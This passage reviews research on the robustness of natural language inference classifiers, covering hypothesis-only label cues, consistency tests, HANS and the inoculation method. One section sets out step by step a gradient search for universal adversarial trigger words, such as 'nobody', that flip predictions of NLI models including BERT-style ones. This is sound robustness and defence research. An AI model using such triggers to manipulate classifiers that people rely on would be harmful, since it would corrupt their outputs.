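A high hypothesis-only score shows that cues are available, but not that a classifier given both sentences uses them. To check whether such classifiers do, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText labelled correctly without the premise, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. They tested three networks trained on both sentences, including DIIN, a larger network for comparing sentences.

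| Network | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

The decomposable attention model scored 23 points lower on hard pairs than on easy ones. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such networks rely heavily on cues and that most of their success comes from easy pairs. The second conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because easy pairs account for about 73% of the model's correct answers, only slightly more than their two-thirds share of the test set.

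The score of 69.4% on hard pairs is also evidence that the model uses the premise. FastText's cues led to the wrong label on these pairs, so a network that relied on the same cues would get nearly all of them wrong. The drop of 23 points may also have other causes, such as more doubtful gold labels among the hard pairs. The model appears to combine cues with comparison of the premise and hypothesis, and the split cannot measure how much each contributes.

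### Cues in hypotheses written by language models

Hypotheses written by language models instead of crowd workers also contain label cues. Proebsting and Poliak gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training premises and all the evaluation premises. When BERT was trained and tested on hypotheses from the same source, without the premises, it correctly labelled between 86% and 96% of the model-written hypotheses and 72% of the human-written ones.

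The language models wrote more repetitive hypotheses than people did. GPT-4 used "swimming" over 16,000 times, mostly in contradictions, where it appeared in roughly a third of the hypotheses. Mistral often wrote that someone was sitting on a bench. Given only the ten most informative words, a simple word-counting classifier scored above 60% on each machine-written set, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

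GPT-4 shared some cues with human writers, such as "outdoors" for entailment and "sleeping" for contradiction. BERT trained on SNLI hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied the SNLI hypotheses, because its own shared few words with those written for the same premises.

Better labelling would not have solved the problem. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. They studied unfiltered output from models released in 2023, so the exact scores may not apply to newer models or to datasets screened for cues.

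### Searching for a universal trigger

If a word predicts a label strongly enough, adding it to a hypothesis may change a classifier's answer. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, developed a method for finding words that do this across a whole dataset. They call such a word or short string a universal trigger. Formally, the search looks for the trigger t that minimises the average loss over the inputs x:

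minimise over t: average of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

Here f is the classifier, (t; x) is the input with the trigger added, and ỹ is the label the attacker wants. The loss L is low when the classifier gives that label a high probability. Unlike training, this search keeps the network's parameters fixed and lowers the loss by changing the added word.

To turn entailment pairs into predicted contradictions, for example, the search works as follows:

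1. Take a batch of entailment pairs and put the word "the" in front of every hypothesis.
2. Run the classifier and compute the loss for the label "contradiction".
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the added word's vector, averaged over the batch. The gradient shows how quickly the loss would change if each number in the vector changed slightly.
4. For every word in the vocabulary, estimate the effect of using it in place of the current word. If e is the current word's vector, e′ the new word's vector and ∇L the gradient, the estimated change in the loss is (e′ − e) · ∇L.
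5. Put each of the 40 words with the lowest estimates into the hypotheses, run the classifier again, and keep the word with the lowest actual loss.
6. Repeat with further batches until the word stops changing.

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how step 4 works. The vector for "the" is (0.2, 0.1) and the gradient is (−2, 1). If "nobody" is (1.0, −0.5), its difference from "the" is (0.8, −0.6), and the estimated change in the loss is 0.8 × (−2) + (−0.6) × 1 = −2.2. If "outdoors" is (−0.6, 0.4), the same calculation gives +1.9, so the search would rank "nobody" above "outdoors".

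The estimate requires only one dot product per word instead of a full run of the classifier. But it assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate from the old word to the new one. This first-order approximation is reliable only for small changes, and two words' vectors can be far apart. Step 5 corrects for this by testing the best candidates directly.

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using the averaged gradients of two models, the decomposable attention model and ESIM, both with GloVe vectors. To test whether the triggers worked on a model the attacker had no access to, they held out a decomposable attention model with ELMo vectors, which depend on the surrounding sentence. They found the triggers on the development set and measured their effect on the test set.

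### What one added word did

The table gives accuracy before and after the attack, averaged over the five best triggers for each label.

| Correct label | ESIM | Decomposable attention | Decomposable attention with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 89.5% → 0.8% | 89.5% → 0.5% | 90.9% → 0.6% |
| neutral | 84.6% → 3.8% | 79.7% → 16.0% | 83.0% → 19.0% |
| contradiction | 86.3% → 78.3% | 84.8% → 66.6% | 85.2% → 65.8% |

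On entailment pairs, accuracy fell almost to zero for all three models. "Nobody" made the decomposable attention model label 99.43% of these pairs contradictions, and "championship" made it label 98.40% of them neutral. Wallace and colleagues also describe accuracy on neutral pairs as nearly zero, but that description fits ESIM better than the other two models. Predictions on contradiction pairs were much harder to change.

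The held-out model did about as badly as the decomposable attention model used in the search, even though it used different word vectors. This suggests that the triggers exploit patterns in the training data that all three models learned.

Comparing the triggers with the known label cues supports this explanation. "Nobody" had the highest PMI of any word for contradiction, and most of the other triggers also ranked near the top for the label they pushed towards. Exceptions included "adoptive", which pushed towards neutral but ranked above only 27% of words for that label. When Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and added words with high PMI for contradiction, the decomposable attention model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked".

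The design of the decomposable attention model may explain how one word can have so much influence. The network G receives each hypothesis word along with its aligned premise words, so training can make it produce a large signal for contradiction whenever the hypothesis word is "nobody", whatever the premise contains. Since the model adds the comparisons, one large value can outweigh several good matches. This explanation is untested because no study of these triggers measured the values inside the network. ESIM must be vulnerable for a somewhat different reason.

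### Why contradictions resist

Verma and Agarwal (2024), in *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, found the same pattern in ELECTRA-small, a newer pretrained language model with the same architecture as BERT. They generated triggers with ESIM and added them to pairs from the SNLI validation set. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 25.8% on entailment pairs and from 86.7% to 25.8% on neutral pairs, but only from 91.1% to 83.6% on contradictions.

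They attribute the difference to cues that contradictions already contain. In Poliak and colleagues' word list, the five most frequent cue words for contradiction occur 312 times in total, compared with 128 for neutral and 57 for entailment. A trigger that pushes towards another label has to overcome any such cue in the original hypothesis.

This can only be part of the answer. The frequencies suggest that Poliak and colleagues counted words in a set of about 10,000 pairs, which would contain about 3,300 contradictions. Words that occur 312 times can appear in at most a tenth of those, but more than four-fifths of the contradictions survived the attack on ELECTRA-small. Many less frequent cues, or some other factor, must protect the rest.

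Wallace and colleagues suggest another reason. Classifiers tend to predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger cannot increase the overlap in every pair. The decomposable attention model's predictions are consistent with this. Without a trigger, it labelled 5.1% of contradictions as entailments, and each of the five best triggers reduced that share, to between 0.03% and 2.9%. Most of the errors the triggers did cause were contradictions labelled as neutral.

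The logic of the task also makes contradictions more robust than entailments to words added to the hypothesis. If a premise rules out "the dog is on a couch", it also rules out "the dog is happily on a couch", because adding a detail to a false statement does not make it true. But a premise may show that a dog is running without showing that it is running happily, so adding "happily" changes the correct label from entailment to neutral. Even a perfect classifier would therefore change its answer more often for entailments.

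### Later searches for triggers

Wallace and colleagues' search needs example sentences, about 9,000 pairs for SNLI. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, showed that an attacker can find triggers without them. Their method first generates artificial inputs by starting with a premise and hypothesis made of repeated words such as "the", then replacing words to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen label. The results are nonsense, such as "porters festivals fluent a playgrounds ratatouille", but they reflect what the network has learned to associate with the label. They then run the usual trigger search on about 400 of these inputs.

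Singla and colleagues attacked ESIM and then tried the same triggers on the decomposable attention model. "Nobody" reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 91% to 0.06% for ESIM and from 90.3% to 0.18% for the decomposable attention model. A search that used real SNLI pairs also found "nobody". Other words transferred less reliably. With "orangutan", accuracy on neutral pairs was 12% for ESIM but 75% for the decomposable attention model. The attacks were again less effective on contradiction pairs, where the three triggers found without data reduced ESIM's accuracy only from 79% to between 66% and 68%.

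In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient search with simpler searches. They do not name the SNLI classifier they attacked. It was probably ESIM, because the paper builds on Wallace and colleagues' public code and its accuracies without triggers closely match those Singla and colleagues report for ESIM.

One of the simpler methods drew words at random and kept those that lowered accuracy the most. It found "sisters", which reduced accuracy on entailment pairs from 91.0% to 0.6%. The gradient search found "mars", which reduced it to 0.1%. So many words work as one-word triggers on SNLI that an attacker evidently does not need gradients to find one.

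Some hand-picked words raised accuracy instead. Adding "because" to neutral hypotheses raised it from 88.1% to 95.7%, as one would expect if the word is a cue for the neutral label. Adding "spaghetti" to contradictions raised it from 79.5% to 89.7%. The added word signals the correct label, so the higher accuracy is not evidence of better inference.

### Does the added word change the right answer?

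An attack is a fair test of over-sensitivity only if the original label remains correct. This is doubtful for "nobody". Verma and Agarwal give the example "nobody a woman makes a purchase from a vendor outside", paired with a premise about a woman buying food from a street vendor. A reader may ignore the first word as a mistake and still choose entailment, or may take the sentence as a clumsy way of saying that nobody makes a purchase and choose contradiction, as the classifier does.

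Wallace and colleagues guarded against this problem when they attacked sentiment classifiers for film reviews. They barred words that express an opinion, because adding "amazing" to a negative review might make the review itself more positive. They describe no such ban on negations for SNLI, and they do not report asking people to relabel the altered pairs. The 99.43% figure therefore shows how strongly the classifier responds to "nobody", but not how many of its new answers are wrong.

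Triggers without a negation are better evidence, but they raise a milder version of the same problem. Adding "sad" or "championship" to the hypothesis made the decomposable attention model label entailment pairs neutral. If the premise doesn't mention sadness or a championship, a careful reader might also decide that the hypothesis no longer follows.

Changes in prediction from neutral to contradiction are harder to justify. Verma and Agarwal added triggers such as "cats" and "cat" to neutral hypotheses, and the share that ELECTRA-small labelled contradictions rose from 6.0% to 73.6%. One altered hypothesis, "cats a funny human kicking", is paired with a premise about a youth kicking a football. Nothing in the premise rules out a cat, so contradiction is the wrong label on either reading of the added word. The classifier seems to rely on an association between cats and contradiction that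 it learned from captions about dogs.

Verma and Agarwal also tested whether random words from the SNLI vocabulary would reduce accuracy as much as the universal triggers. The random words reduced accuracy on entailment pairs by 19 points, compared with 64 for the triggers, and on neutral pairs by 3 points, compared with 61. Bad grammar alone therefore explains little of the triggers' effect on neutral pairs, though it may explain part of their effect on entailment pairs.

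The near-zero accuracies on entailment pairs are thus weak evidence of over-sensitivity, but the results for neutral pairs with words such as "cats" are stronger evidence. A firmer estimate would require people to label the altered pairs without knowing the original labels.

### Training the cues away

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting the easy pairs from the training data, the most direct remedy, can create new cues. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a cue for those labels. Deleting easy pairs also removes useful information, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across the labels instead.

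Verma and Agarwal tried something similar with ELECTRA-small. After ordinary training on SNLI, they trained the model for one more pass on 6,000 training pairs and added triggers to half of them. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Correct label | Unaltered, before | Unaltered, after | With triggers, before | With triggers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | 90.2% | 88.9% | 25.8% | 90.1% |
| neutral | 86.7% | 84.8% | 25.8% | 87.5% |
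| contradiction | 91.1% | 91.2% | 83.6% | 92.0% |

Accuracy with triggers recovered completely, but accuracy on unaltered entailment and neutral pairs fell by between one and two points. Verma and Agarwal conclude that the model unlearned its false associations.

The extra training may only have taught the model new cues. Afterwards, accuracy was higher with triggers than without them for all three labels, although a stray word should not make inference easier. In the test, each label had its own triggers, with "nobody" used for entailment, "cats" for neutral and "joyously" for contradiction. If the extra training data paired them in the same way, the model could have learned that an out-of-place "nobody" at the start of a hypothesis means entailment. Verma and Agarwal say that the triggers were uniformly distributed in the training data, which may mean that each one appeared equally often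 with every label. They do not report a test in which the triggers switch labels, or the retrained model's results on hard pairs or on new triggers generated against it.

Arockiaraj and colleagues generated new triggers during training, but only for a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, so their results are indirect evidence about SNLI. In each of 100 rounds, they searched for triggers that would make the classifier label negative reviews as positive, added those triggers to training examples, and retrained the classifier.

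| Training data in the later rounds | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy with triggers |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.5% | 3.0% |
| Original reviews plus altered copies of all of them | 78.0% | 32.9% |
| Altered copies only | 83.9% | 48.8% |

Training on altered copies alone worked best and did not reduce accuracy on ordinary reviews, but the attack still caused errors on more than half of the negative reviews. Arockiaraj and colleagues report considerable random variation between rounds, so the difference between the two training methods may not be reliable.

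## Tests of word meaning, logical consistency and word order

Universal triggers add a stray word to an otherwise unchanged sentence pair. Other tests change the meaning of the hypothesis in a known way, or swap the two sentences, and check whether the classifier's answer changes as it should. Most of these other tests measure under-sensitivity. The decomposable attention model did badly on all of them, and different training fixed only some of its failures.

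### Replacing one word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from the SNLI training set and made each hypothesis by replacing a single word or short noun phrase. A synonym or a more general term should give an entailment. An opposite, or an alternative that excludes the original, should give a contradiction, as when "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar". Every replacement word occurs in both the SNLI training data and GloVe, so no system could fail because a word was new to it. To remove nonsense such as "Michael Syria" for "Michael Jordan", they dropped sentences in which the new word formed a two-word sequence rare in Wikipedia.

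Three Mechanical Turk workers judged whether the two sentences in each pair described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. Glockner and colleagues discarded a pair if any worker answered yes to the last question, and used the majority answers to the first two to label the rest. Of the 8,193 remaining pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1% on this set and 87.7% on the SNLI test set, so people find the new pairs easier.

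The classifiers found them harder:

| System | SNLI test set | New set | New set, with MultiNLI added to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | not reported |
| WordNet rule | not reported | 85.8% | not applicable |

The Residual-Stacked-Encoder is an LSTM network that encodes each sentence separately. The last two systems use WordNet, a hand-built database that records which words are synonyms, which are opposites, and which are more general or more specific than others.

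About 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the table. Glockner and colleagues therefore recommend the set only as a supplement to the SNLI test set. The low scores show that the networks often failed to detect a contradiction when only one word had changed. The decomposable attention model labelled about 46% of the pairs correctly, not counting the synonym pairs.

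Accuracy varied widely by type of word:

| Category | Example | Pairs | Decomposable attention | ESIM | KIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | happy, joyful | 894 | 97.5% | 99.7% | 92.1% |
| Instruments | harmonica, harp | 65 | 96.9% | 90.8% | 96.9% |
| Colours | red, blue | 699 | 85.0% | 96.1% | 98.3% |
| Rooms | kitchen, bathroom | 595 | 59.2% | 69.4% | 77.6% |
| Cardinal numbers | five, seven | 759 | 53.5% | 75.5% | 93.4% |
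| Antonyms | loves, dislikes | 1,147 | 41.6% | 70.4% | 86.5% |
| Nationalities | Greek, Italian | 755 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 73.5% |
| Planets | Mars, Venus | 60 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Countries | Mexico, Peru | 613 | 15.2% | 25.4% | 70.8% |
| Ordinal numbers | fifth, 16th | 663 | 2.1% | 21.0% | 56.6% |

The high score on synonyms is weak evidence that the model has learned which words are synonyms. A classifier that predicts "entailment" whenever the two sentences share nearly all their words would also score well on them, and Glockner and colleagues think this explains the result.

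The decomposable attention model was less accurate on contradictions when the two contradicting words had more similar vectors. It got 46.2% of the pairs right when the cosine similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6 (1 means that the vectors point the same way) and 20.2% when it was between 0.9 and 1.0. If "Mexico" and "Peru" have almost the same vector, the comparison network G receives almost the same input for "Mexico" with "Peru" as for "Mexico" with "Mexico". ESIM, unlike the decomposable attention model, adjusts its word vectors during training and can move these two apart.

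ESIM learned such distinctions mainly from examples of the same word pair. Its accuracy was 40.2% when the training data had no contradiction examples with the original word in the premise and the new word in the hypothesis, 70.6% with one to four such examples, and 98.5% with a hundred or more. Glockner and colleagues call this a very inefficient way to learn what words mean.

KIM is ESIM with WordNet added. Its attention step takes account of whether WordNet links two words, and its comparison step receives a vector that encodes the type of link. It can therefore identify "Mexico" and "Peru" as different members of one category even when their word vectors nearly coincide. This raised accuracy by 18 points on the new set but by less than one point on the SNLI test set, which evidently contains few pairs that depend on such knowledge. The simpler WordNet rule looks up the two words that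 differ and predicts a contradiction if they are opposites or share a close parent category. The rule got every planet pair right but KIM got only 5% right, so giving a network the information does not ensure that it uses it.

Aligning words may be a handicap for some categories. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (Talman, Yli-Jyrä and Tiedemann, 2018) tested two networks that encode each sentence separately and never align words. Both scored about 65% overall, the same as ESIM, but they got 77% and 81% of the country pairs right, against 25% for ESIM. They were no better than ESIM with ordinal numbers, and both scored below 8%.

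### Contradictions that hold in only one direction

A classifier's answers can also conflict with one another, and testing for such conflicts requires no labels. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, give five rules that correct answers should satisfy. Here ent(A, B) means that A entails B, and con and neu stand for contradiction and neutral.

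| Rule | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | ent(A, A) | Every sentence entails itself. |
| R2 | con(A, B) ⇒ con(B, A) | Contradiction works in both directions. |
| R3 | ent(A, B) ⇒ not con(B, A) | If A entails B, then B does not contradict A. |
| R4 | neu(A, B) ⇒ not con(B, A) | If B is neutral given A, then B does not contradict A. |
| R5 | ent(A, B) and ent(B, C) ⇒ ent(A, C) | Entailment carries over a chain. |

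Because a pair has exactly one label, R3 and R4 together state the same requirement as R2 with the sentences swapped. Minervini and Riedel checked the first four rules on the SNLI training set by running three networks on every pair in both orders. The third network, cBiLSTM, is an LSTM that processes the premise and then the hypothesis. For each rule, the table gives the network's violations as a share of the cases that meet the rule's condition. The last column gives the share of the 549,367 training pairs that the network labelled a contradiction in one order but not in the other, calculated by adding up the violations of R2, R3 and R4.

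| Network | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 | Contradiction in one order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 0.09% | 16.70% | 5.92% | 16.32% | 12.7% |
| ESIM | 1.00% | 9.84% | 3.23% | 10.08% | 7.5% |
| cBiLSTM | 23.76% | 46.17% | 12.29% | 18.91% | 25.2% |

The decomposable attention model almost never breaks R1, because every word has an exact match when a sentence is paired with itself. Its one-way contradictions are probably due partly to label cues such as "nobody". The swap moves these words into the premise, where the model learned to treat them differently. Swapped pairs also differ from the training data because the longer sentence comes second.

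To find worse violations, Minervini and Riedel needed a measure of how badly a network breaks a rule. Their inconsistency loss compares the probability that the network gives to the rule's condition with the probability it gives to the conclusion:

inconsistency loss = max(0, p(condition) − p(conclusion))

For R2 this is max(0, p(con | A, B) − p(con | B, A)). It is largest when the network assigns probability 1 to A contradicting B and probability 0 to B contradicting A. R5 has two conditions, and the calculation uses the smaller of their probabilities.

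The search for violations has four steps:

1. Take sentences from the training set, or generate some with a language model.
2. Make many small edits to them. An edit changes a word, deletes a phrase, or inserts a phrase from another sentence.
3. Discard results that the language model finds too improbable, to keep the sentences readable.
4. Keep the version with the highest inconsistency loss.

One search started from "A man in uniform is pushing a medical bed" and a second sentence about a man pushing something. The decomposable attention model was consistent on this pair, with a loss of 0.01. The search then replaced "pushing" in the second sentence, which became "a man is carrying something". With that sentence as the premise, the model gave a probability of 0.93 to contradiction. With the order reversed, it preferred another label, at 0.72. The published loss is 0.92, so the probability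 of contradiction in the reversed order must have been about 0.01:

max(0, 0.93 − 0.01) = 0.92

People may disagree about whether someone pushing a bed is also carrying something. Whatever they decide, the model is wrong in at least one direction, which is how the method finds errors without being given the right answers. Some of the method's sentences are still odd, such as "A dog is hosting an event", which passed the language model's check.

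Minervini and Riedel then used the loss for training. Starting from networks already trained on SNLI, they made ten more passes over the data and minimised

ordinary loss + λ × inconsistency loss on the worst violations found,

where λ sets how much consistency counts. The search ran again for each batch of examples, so the violations kept up with the changing network.

They tested the result on SNLI and on a separate set of SNLI test pairs for each network. Each set contained the 100 pairs with the highest inconsistency loss for that network, plus copies with the two sentences swapped, which they labelled by hand.

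| Test set | Decomposable attention, before → after | ESIM, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 86.3% → 86.4% | 87.3% → 87.6% |
| Pairs on which decomposable attention was least consistent | 47.4% → 83.3% | 72.4% → 89.1% |
| Pairs on which ESIM was least consistent | 55.7% → 71.4% | 52.1% → 78.1% |

The score of 47.4% is low partly because of how the pairs were chosen. If the correct labels obey the rules, a network that predicts contradiction in only one order must get at least one of the two orders wrong, so it cannot score above 50% on pairs chosen for that fault. (ESIM's 52.1% on its own pairs slightly exceeds this limit, probably because a few of the labels break the rules too.) The gains on pairs chosen for the other network are better evidence, because the selection did not limit the starting score in this way.

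A network that answered "neutral" to everything would satisfy R2 to R5, but the regularised networks did not do this, since their accuracy on SNLI was unchanged. For the same reason, neither the inconsistency nor its repair could have been detected from accuracy on the SNLI test set.

### Training examples from dictionaries and rules

WordNet can supply training examples instead of becoming part of the network. Kang, Khot and colleagues (2018), in *AdvEntuRe*, did this with the decomposable attention model, in the version with intra-sentence attention. They used four sources:

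- WordNet, where replacing a word with a synonym or a more general term gives an entailment and replacing it with an opposite gives a contradiction
- PPDB, a collection of paraphrases, from which they took 24,273 word pairs that give entailments
- 12,508 replacement patterns from SICK, each with its own label
- one handwritten rule, which adds "not" to a sentence to produce a contradiction

A sentence paired with its own altered copy is an easy example because the two differ by only a word or so. Kang and colleagues therefore also combined the rules with existing pairs. If a premise entails a hypothesis and the hypothesis entails its altered version, the premise entails the altered version too. From the premise "A man is playing soccer" and the hypothesis "A man is playing a game", the method derives the new hypothesis "A person is playing a game". Some combinations don't determine the label,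 such as when the premise contradicts the hypothesis and the altered version is more general than the hypothesis.

The rules assign labels without regard to context and sometimes make mistakes. For example, WordNet lists "atmosphere" as a synonym of "air", so "air" was replaced with "atmosphere" in a sentence about a motorcyclist who "catches some air" off a hill.

A fifth source was a neural network that generates a hypothesis for a given premise and label. When Kang and colleagues combined it with the rules, they trained the generator and the classifier against each other, rewarding the generator for hypotheses that the classifier labeled incorrectly. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set.

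| Share of the SNLI training data | No added examples | Rules | Neural writer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.7% | 60.5% | 58.4% | 59.3% |
| 10% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 75.7% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| 100% | 84.5% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 83.3% |

With about 5,500 training pairs, the rules added 2.8 points. The gain shrank as the training data grew and disappeared with the full corpus. Training the model that writes examples against the classifier never beat the rules alone. In a separate run on 5% of the data, the PPDB paraphrases by themselves gave the largest gain, 3.6 points. This makes sense because many entailed hypotheses in the corpus are light rewordings of a caption.

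The rules may still teach something to a model trained on all of SNLI, because the SNLI test set is a poor measure of word knowledge. KIM gained less than a point on it but 18 points on the one-word replacements. Kang and colleagues found a larger gain on the 201 SNLI test pairs that contain "not", "never" or a similar word. The negation rule raised accuracy on these pairs from 76.6% to 82.7%, which is only about 12 more correct answers. More than half of the pairs are contradictions, so a stronger association between "not" and contradiction could explain part of the improvement.

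### Reversed sentences

Kang and colleagues also report that the decomposable attention model, given the premise "The red box is in the blue box", was 92.1% confident that the blue box is in the red box. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, turned errors of this type into a systematic test. A program found the main verb, subject and object of an SNLI hypothesis and rewrote it in the passive, which keeps the label. If the original pair was an entailment, the program also swapped subject and object in the passive sentence and labelled the result a contradiction. For example:

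| Hypothesis | Version | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A woman is using a large umbrella. | original | entailment |
| A large umbrella is being used by a woman. | passive | entailment |
| A woman is being used by a large umbrella. | reversed passive | contradiction |

The transformation determines each label. To keep the labels correct, Kim and colleagues left out verbs such as "meet" and "kiss", whose meaning stays the same when subject and object are swapped. The test set has 2,325 passives and 722 reversed passives. Kim and colleagues tested three networks trained on SNLI, then retrained them with about 169,000 added examples of both kinds. The third network was OpenAI's 2018 pretrained transformer, which, like BERT, consists of stacked attention layers.

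| Network | Original, before → after | Passive, before → after | Reversed passive, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.6% → 85.2% | 83.0% → 73.3% | 1.1% → 50.4% |
| ESIM | 87.9% → 87.8% | 80.8% → 86.7% | 1.4% → 98.3% |
| Pretrained transformer | 89.8% → 89.5% | 84.3% → 89.2% | 5.4% → 99.2% |

Before retraining, all three networks accepted almost every reversed sentence as entailed. Retraining corrected this in ESIM and the transformer, but the decomposable attention model could fix its errors on reversals only by making errors on passives. A passive and its reversal contain the same words, apart from an occasional "is" for "are", so the order-invariant model must give both the same label and get one of them wrong. The figures closely match this explanation. If the model got 50.4% of the 722 reversals right, it can have got at most 49.6% of the matching passives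 right. That leaves an accuracy of about 84% on all the other passives, roughly the same as before retraining.

The near-perfect scores of ESIM and the transformer are less impressive than they look, because many reversed sentences, such as "A man is being worn by a hat", are absurd enough to reject without the premise. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the same data recognised 96.0% of the reversed sentences as contradictions.

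Kim and colleagues made two harder tests from FEVER, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia. In one, they swapped the names of two people, so that "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". A hypothesis-only classifier got 15.9% of these right. After retraining, ESIM scored 62.3% and the transformer 75.4%, while the decomposable attention model scored 14.5%. The test had only 69 examples, and swapped names made up less than 1% of the training data.

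In the other test, they inserted invented dates of birth and death after a person's name in the premise and wrote a hypothesis such as "Emilia Clarke died in April". The three labels were equally common. Before retraining, all three networks scored at or below chance. Retraining raised ESIM's accuracy to 96.8% and the transformer's to 99.3%, but the decomposable attention model's only to 47.0%. This is the best evidence in the paper that ESIM and the transformer learned to use word order, because a random date is as plausible for a birth as for a death.

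### The HANS test of word overlap

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) proposed a general explanation for such errors. They suspected that classifiers rely on three shortcuts, each a special case of the one before. To test this, they built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set on which the shortcuts fail.

| Shortcut | What the classifier assumes | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly accepted |
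|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any sentence made from its words. | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words. | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in it. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

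For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They filled each template 1,000 times, which produced 30,000 pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any combination, to avoid absurd sentences like the one about the hat. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear. Three linguists who had not seen the set before averaged 97% accuracy on a sample. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, with similar accuracy on both labels.

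They tested four networks trained on MultiNLI rather than SNLI: the decomposable attention model, ESIM, BERT and a version of SPINN. All four almost always answered "entailment", so they were nearly perfect on the half of HANS where that is correct. On the other half, the decomposable attention model and ESIM scored close to zero for all three shortcuts. BERT did better on some types of example but got none of the subject-object swaps right.

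Changing the corpus has little effect on the decomposable attention model's errors on swapped words. The basic model ignores word order, so it must give the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors" the same label as the premise paired with itself. In Minervini and Riedel's tests, the model trained on SNLI labelled a sentence paired with itself as entailment in 99.9% of cases.

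### Missing examples or an inability to learn

These networks may fail because their training data include few examples that contradict the shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples in which the lexical overlap shortcut gives the right answer and 261 in which it doesn't. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a network can handle them by learning a second shortcut about negation.

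Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, describe a method for testing whether a network fails a challenge set because of its training data. Other researchers had named the method inoculation. Researchers add a small part of the challenge data to the training set and test the network again. If it now passes, and still does well on the original test, the original training data were at fault. If it still fails, the weakness probably lies in the network or the training method.

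McCoy and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates, equal to about 8% of the MultiNLI training set. ESIM, SPINN and BERT then did very well on HANS. The decomposable attention model still failed wherever the answer depended on word order, and its accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. The objection therefore holds for ESIM and BERT, whose accuracy on MultiNLI rose slightly, but not for the decomposable attention model on word order, as expected from the proof that it is order-invariant. SPINN's case is less clear because it learned the templates but lost three points on MultiNLI.

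The decomposable attention model's errors on word meaning seem to come partly from its training data. Adding MultiNLI to that data raised its score on the one-word replacements by 14 points without any change to the network. Adding SciTail, a smaller set built from science exams, lowered the score by 3 points, so the benefit depended on the kind of data added. The model's fixed word vectors probably also limit its score. The model sometimes labels a pair of sentences a contradiction in one order but not in the other. This seems to be a fault of training alone, because the same network became far more consistent once consistency was part of its training loss.

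Passing a test after retraining doesn't prove that a network has learned the general rule. McCoy and colleagues checked this by withholding some templates from BERT's added training data. BERT did well on withheld templates with adverbs such as "certainly" and "probably" at the start of the sentence. But when the added data contained only passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses, BERT got 0% right on passive premises that did. It had apparently learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means non-entailment. The added training did, however, improve BERT's results on another team's sentences, which compared two animals or people in constructions that HANS does not contain. The improvement was large on short sentences and modest on long ones.

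### Scores of later models

The results for the decomposable attention model and ESIM are now out of date. By 2019, pretrained models had nearly solved the one-word replacements, though not HANS. Chien and Kalita tested two sizes of BERT and MT-DNN, a version of BERT trained further on nine language tasks, all trained on MultiNLI. ESIM's score on the Glockner set is the one originally reported, for a model trained on SNLI.

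| Test | ESIM | BERT base | BERT large | MT-DNN large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glockner set | 65.6% | 92.2% | 94.2% | 94.8% |
| HANS non-entailments, lexical overlap | 1.6% | 54.7% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
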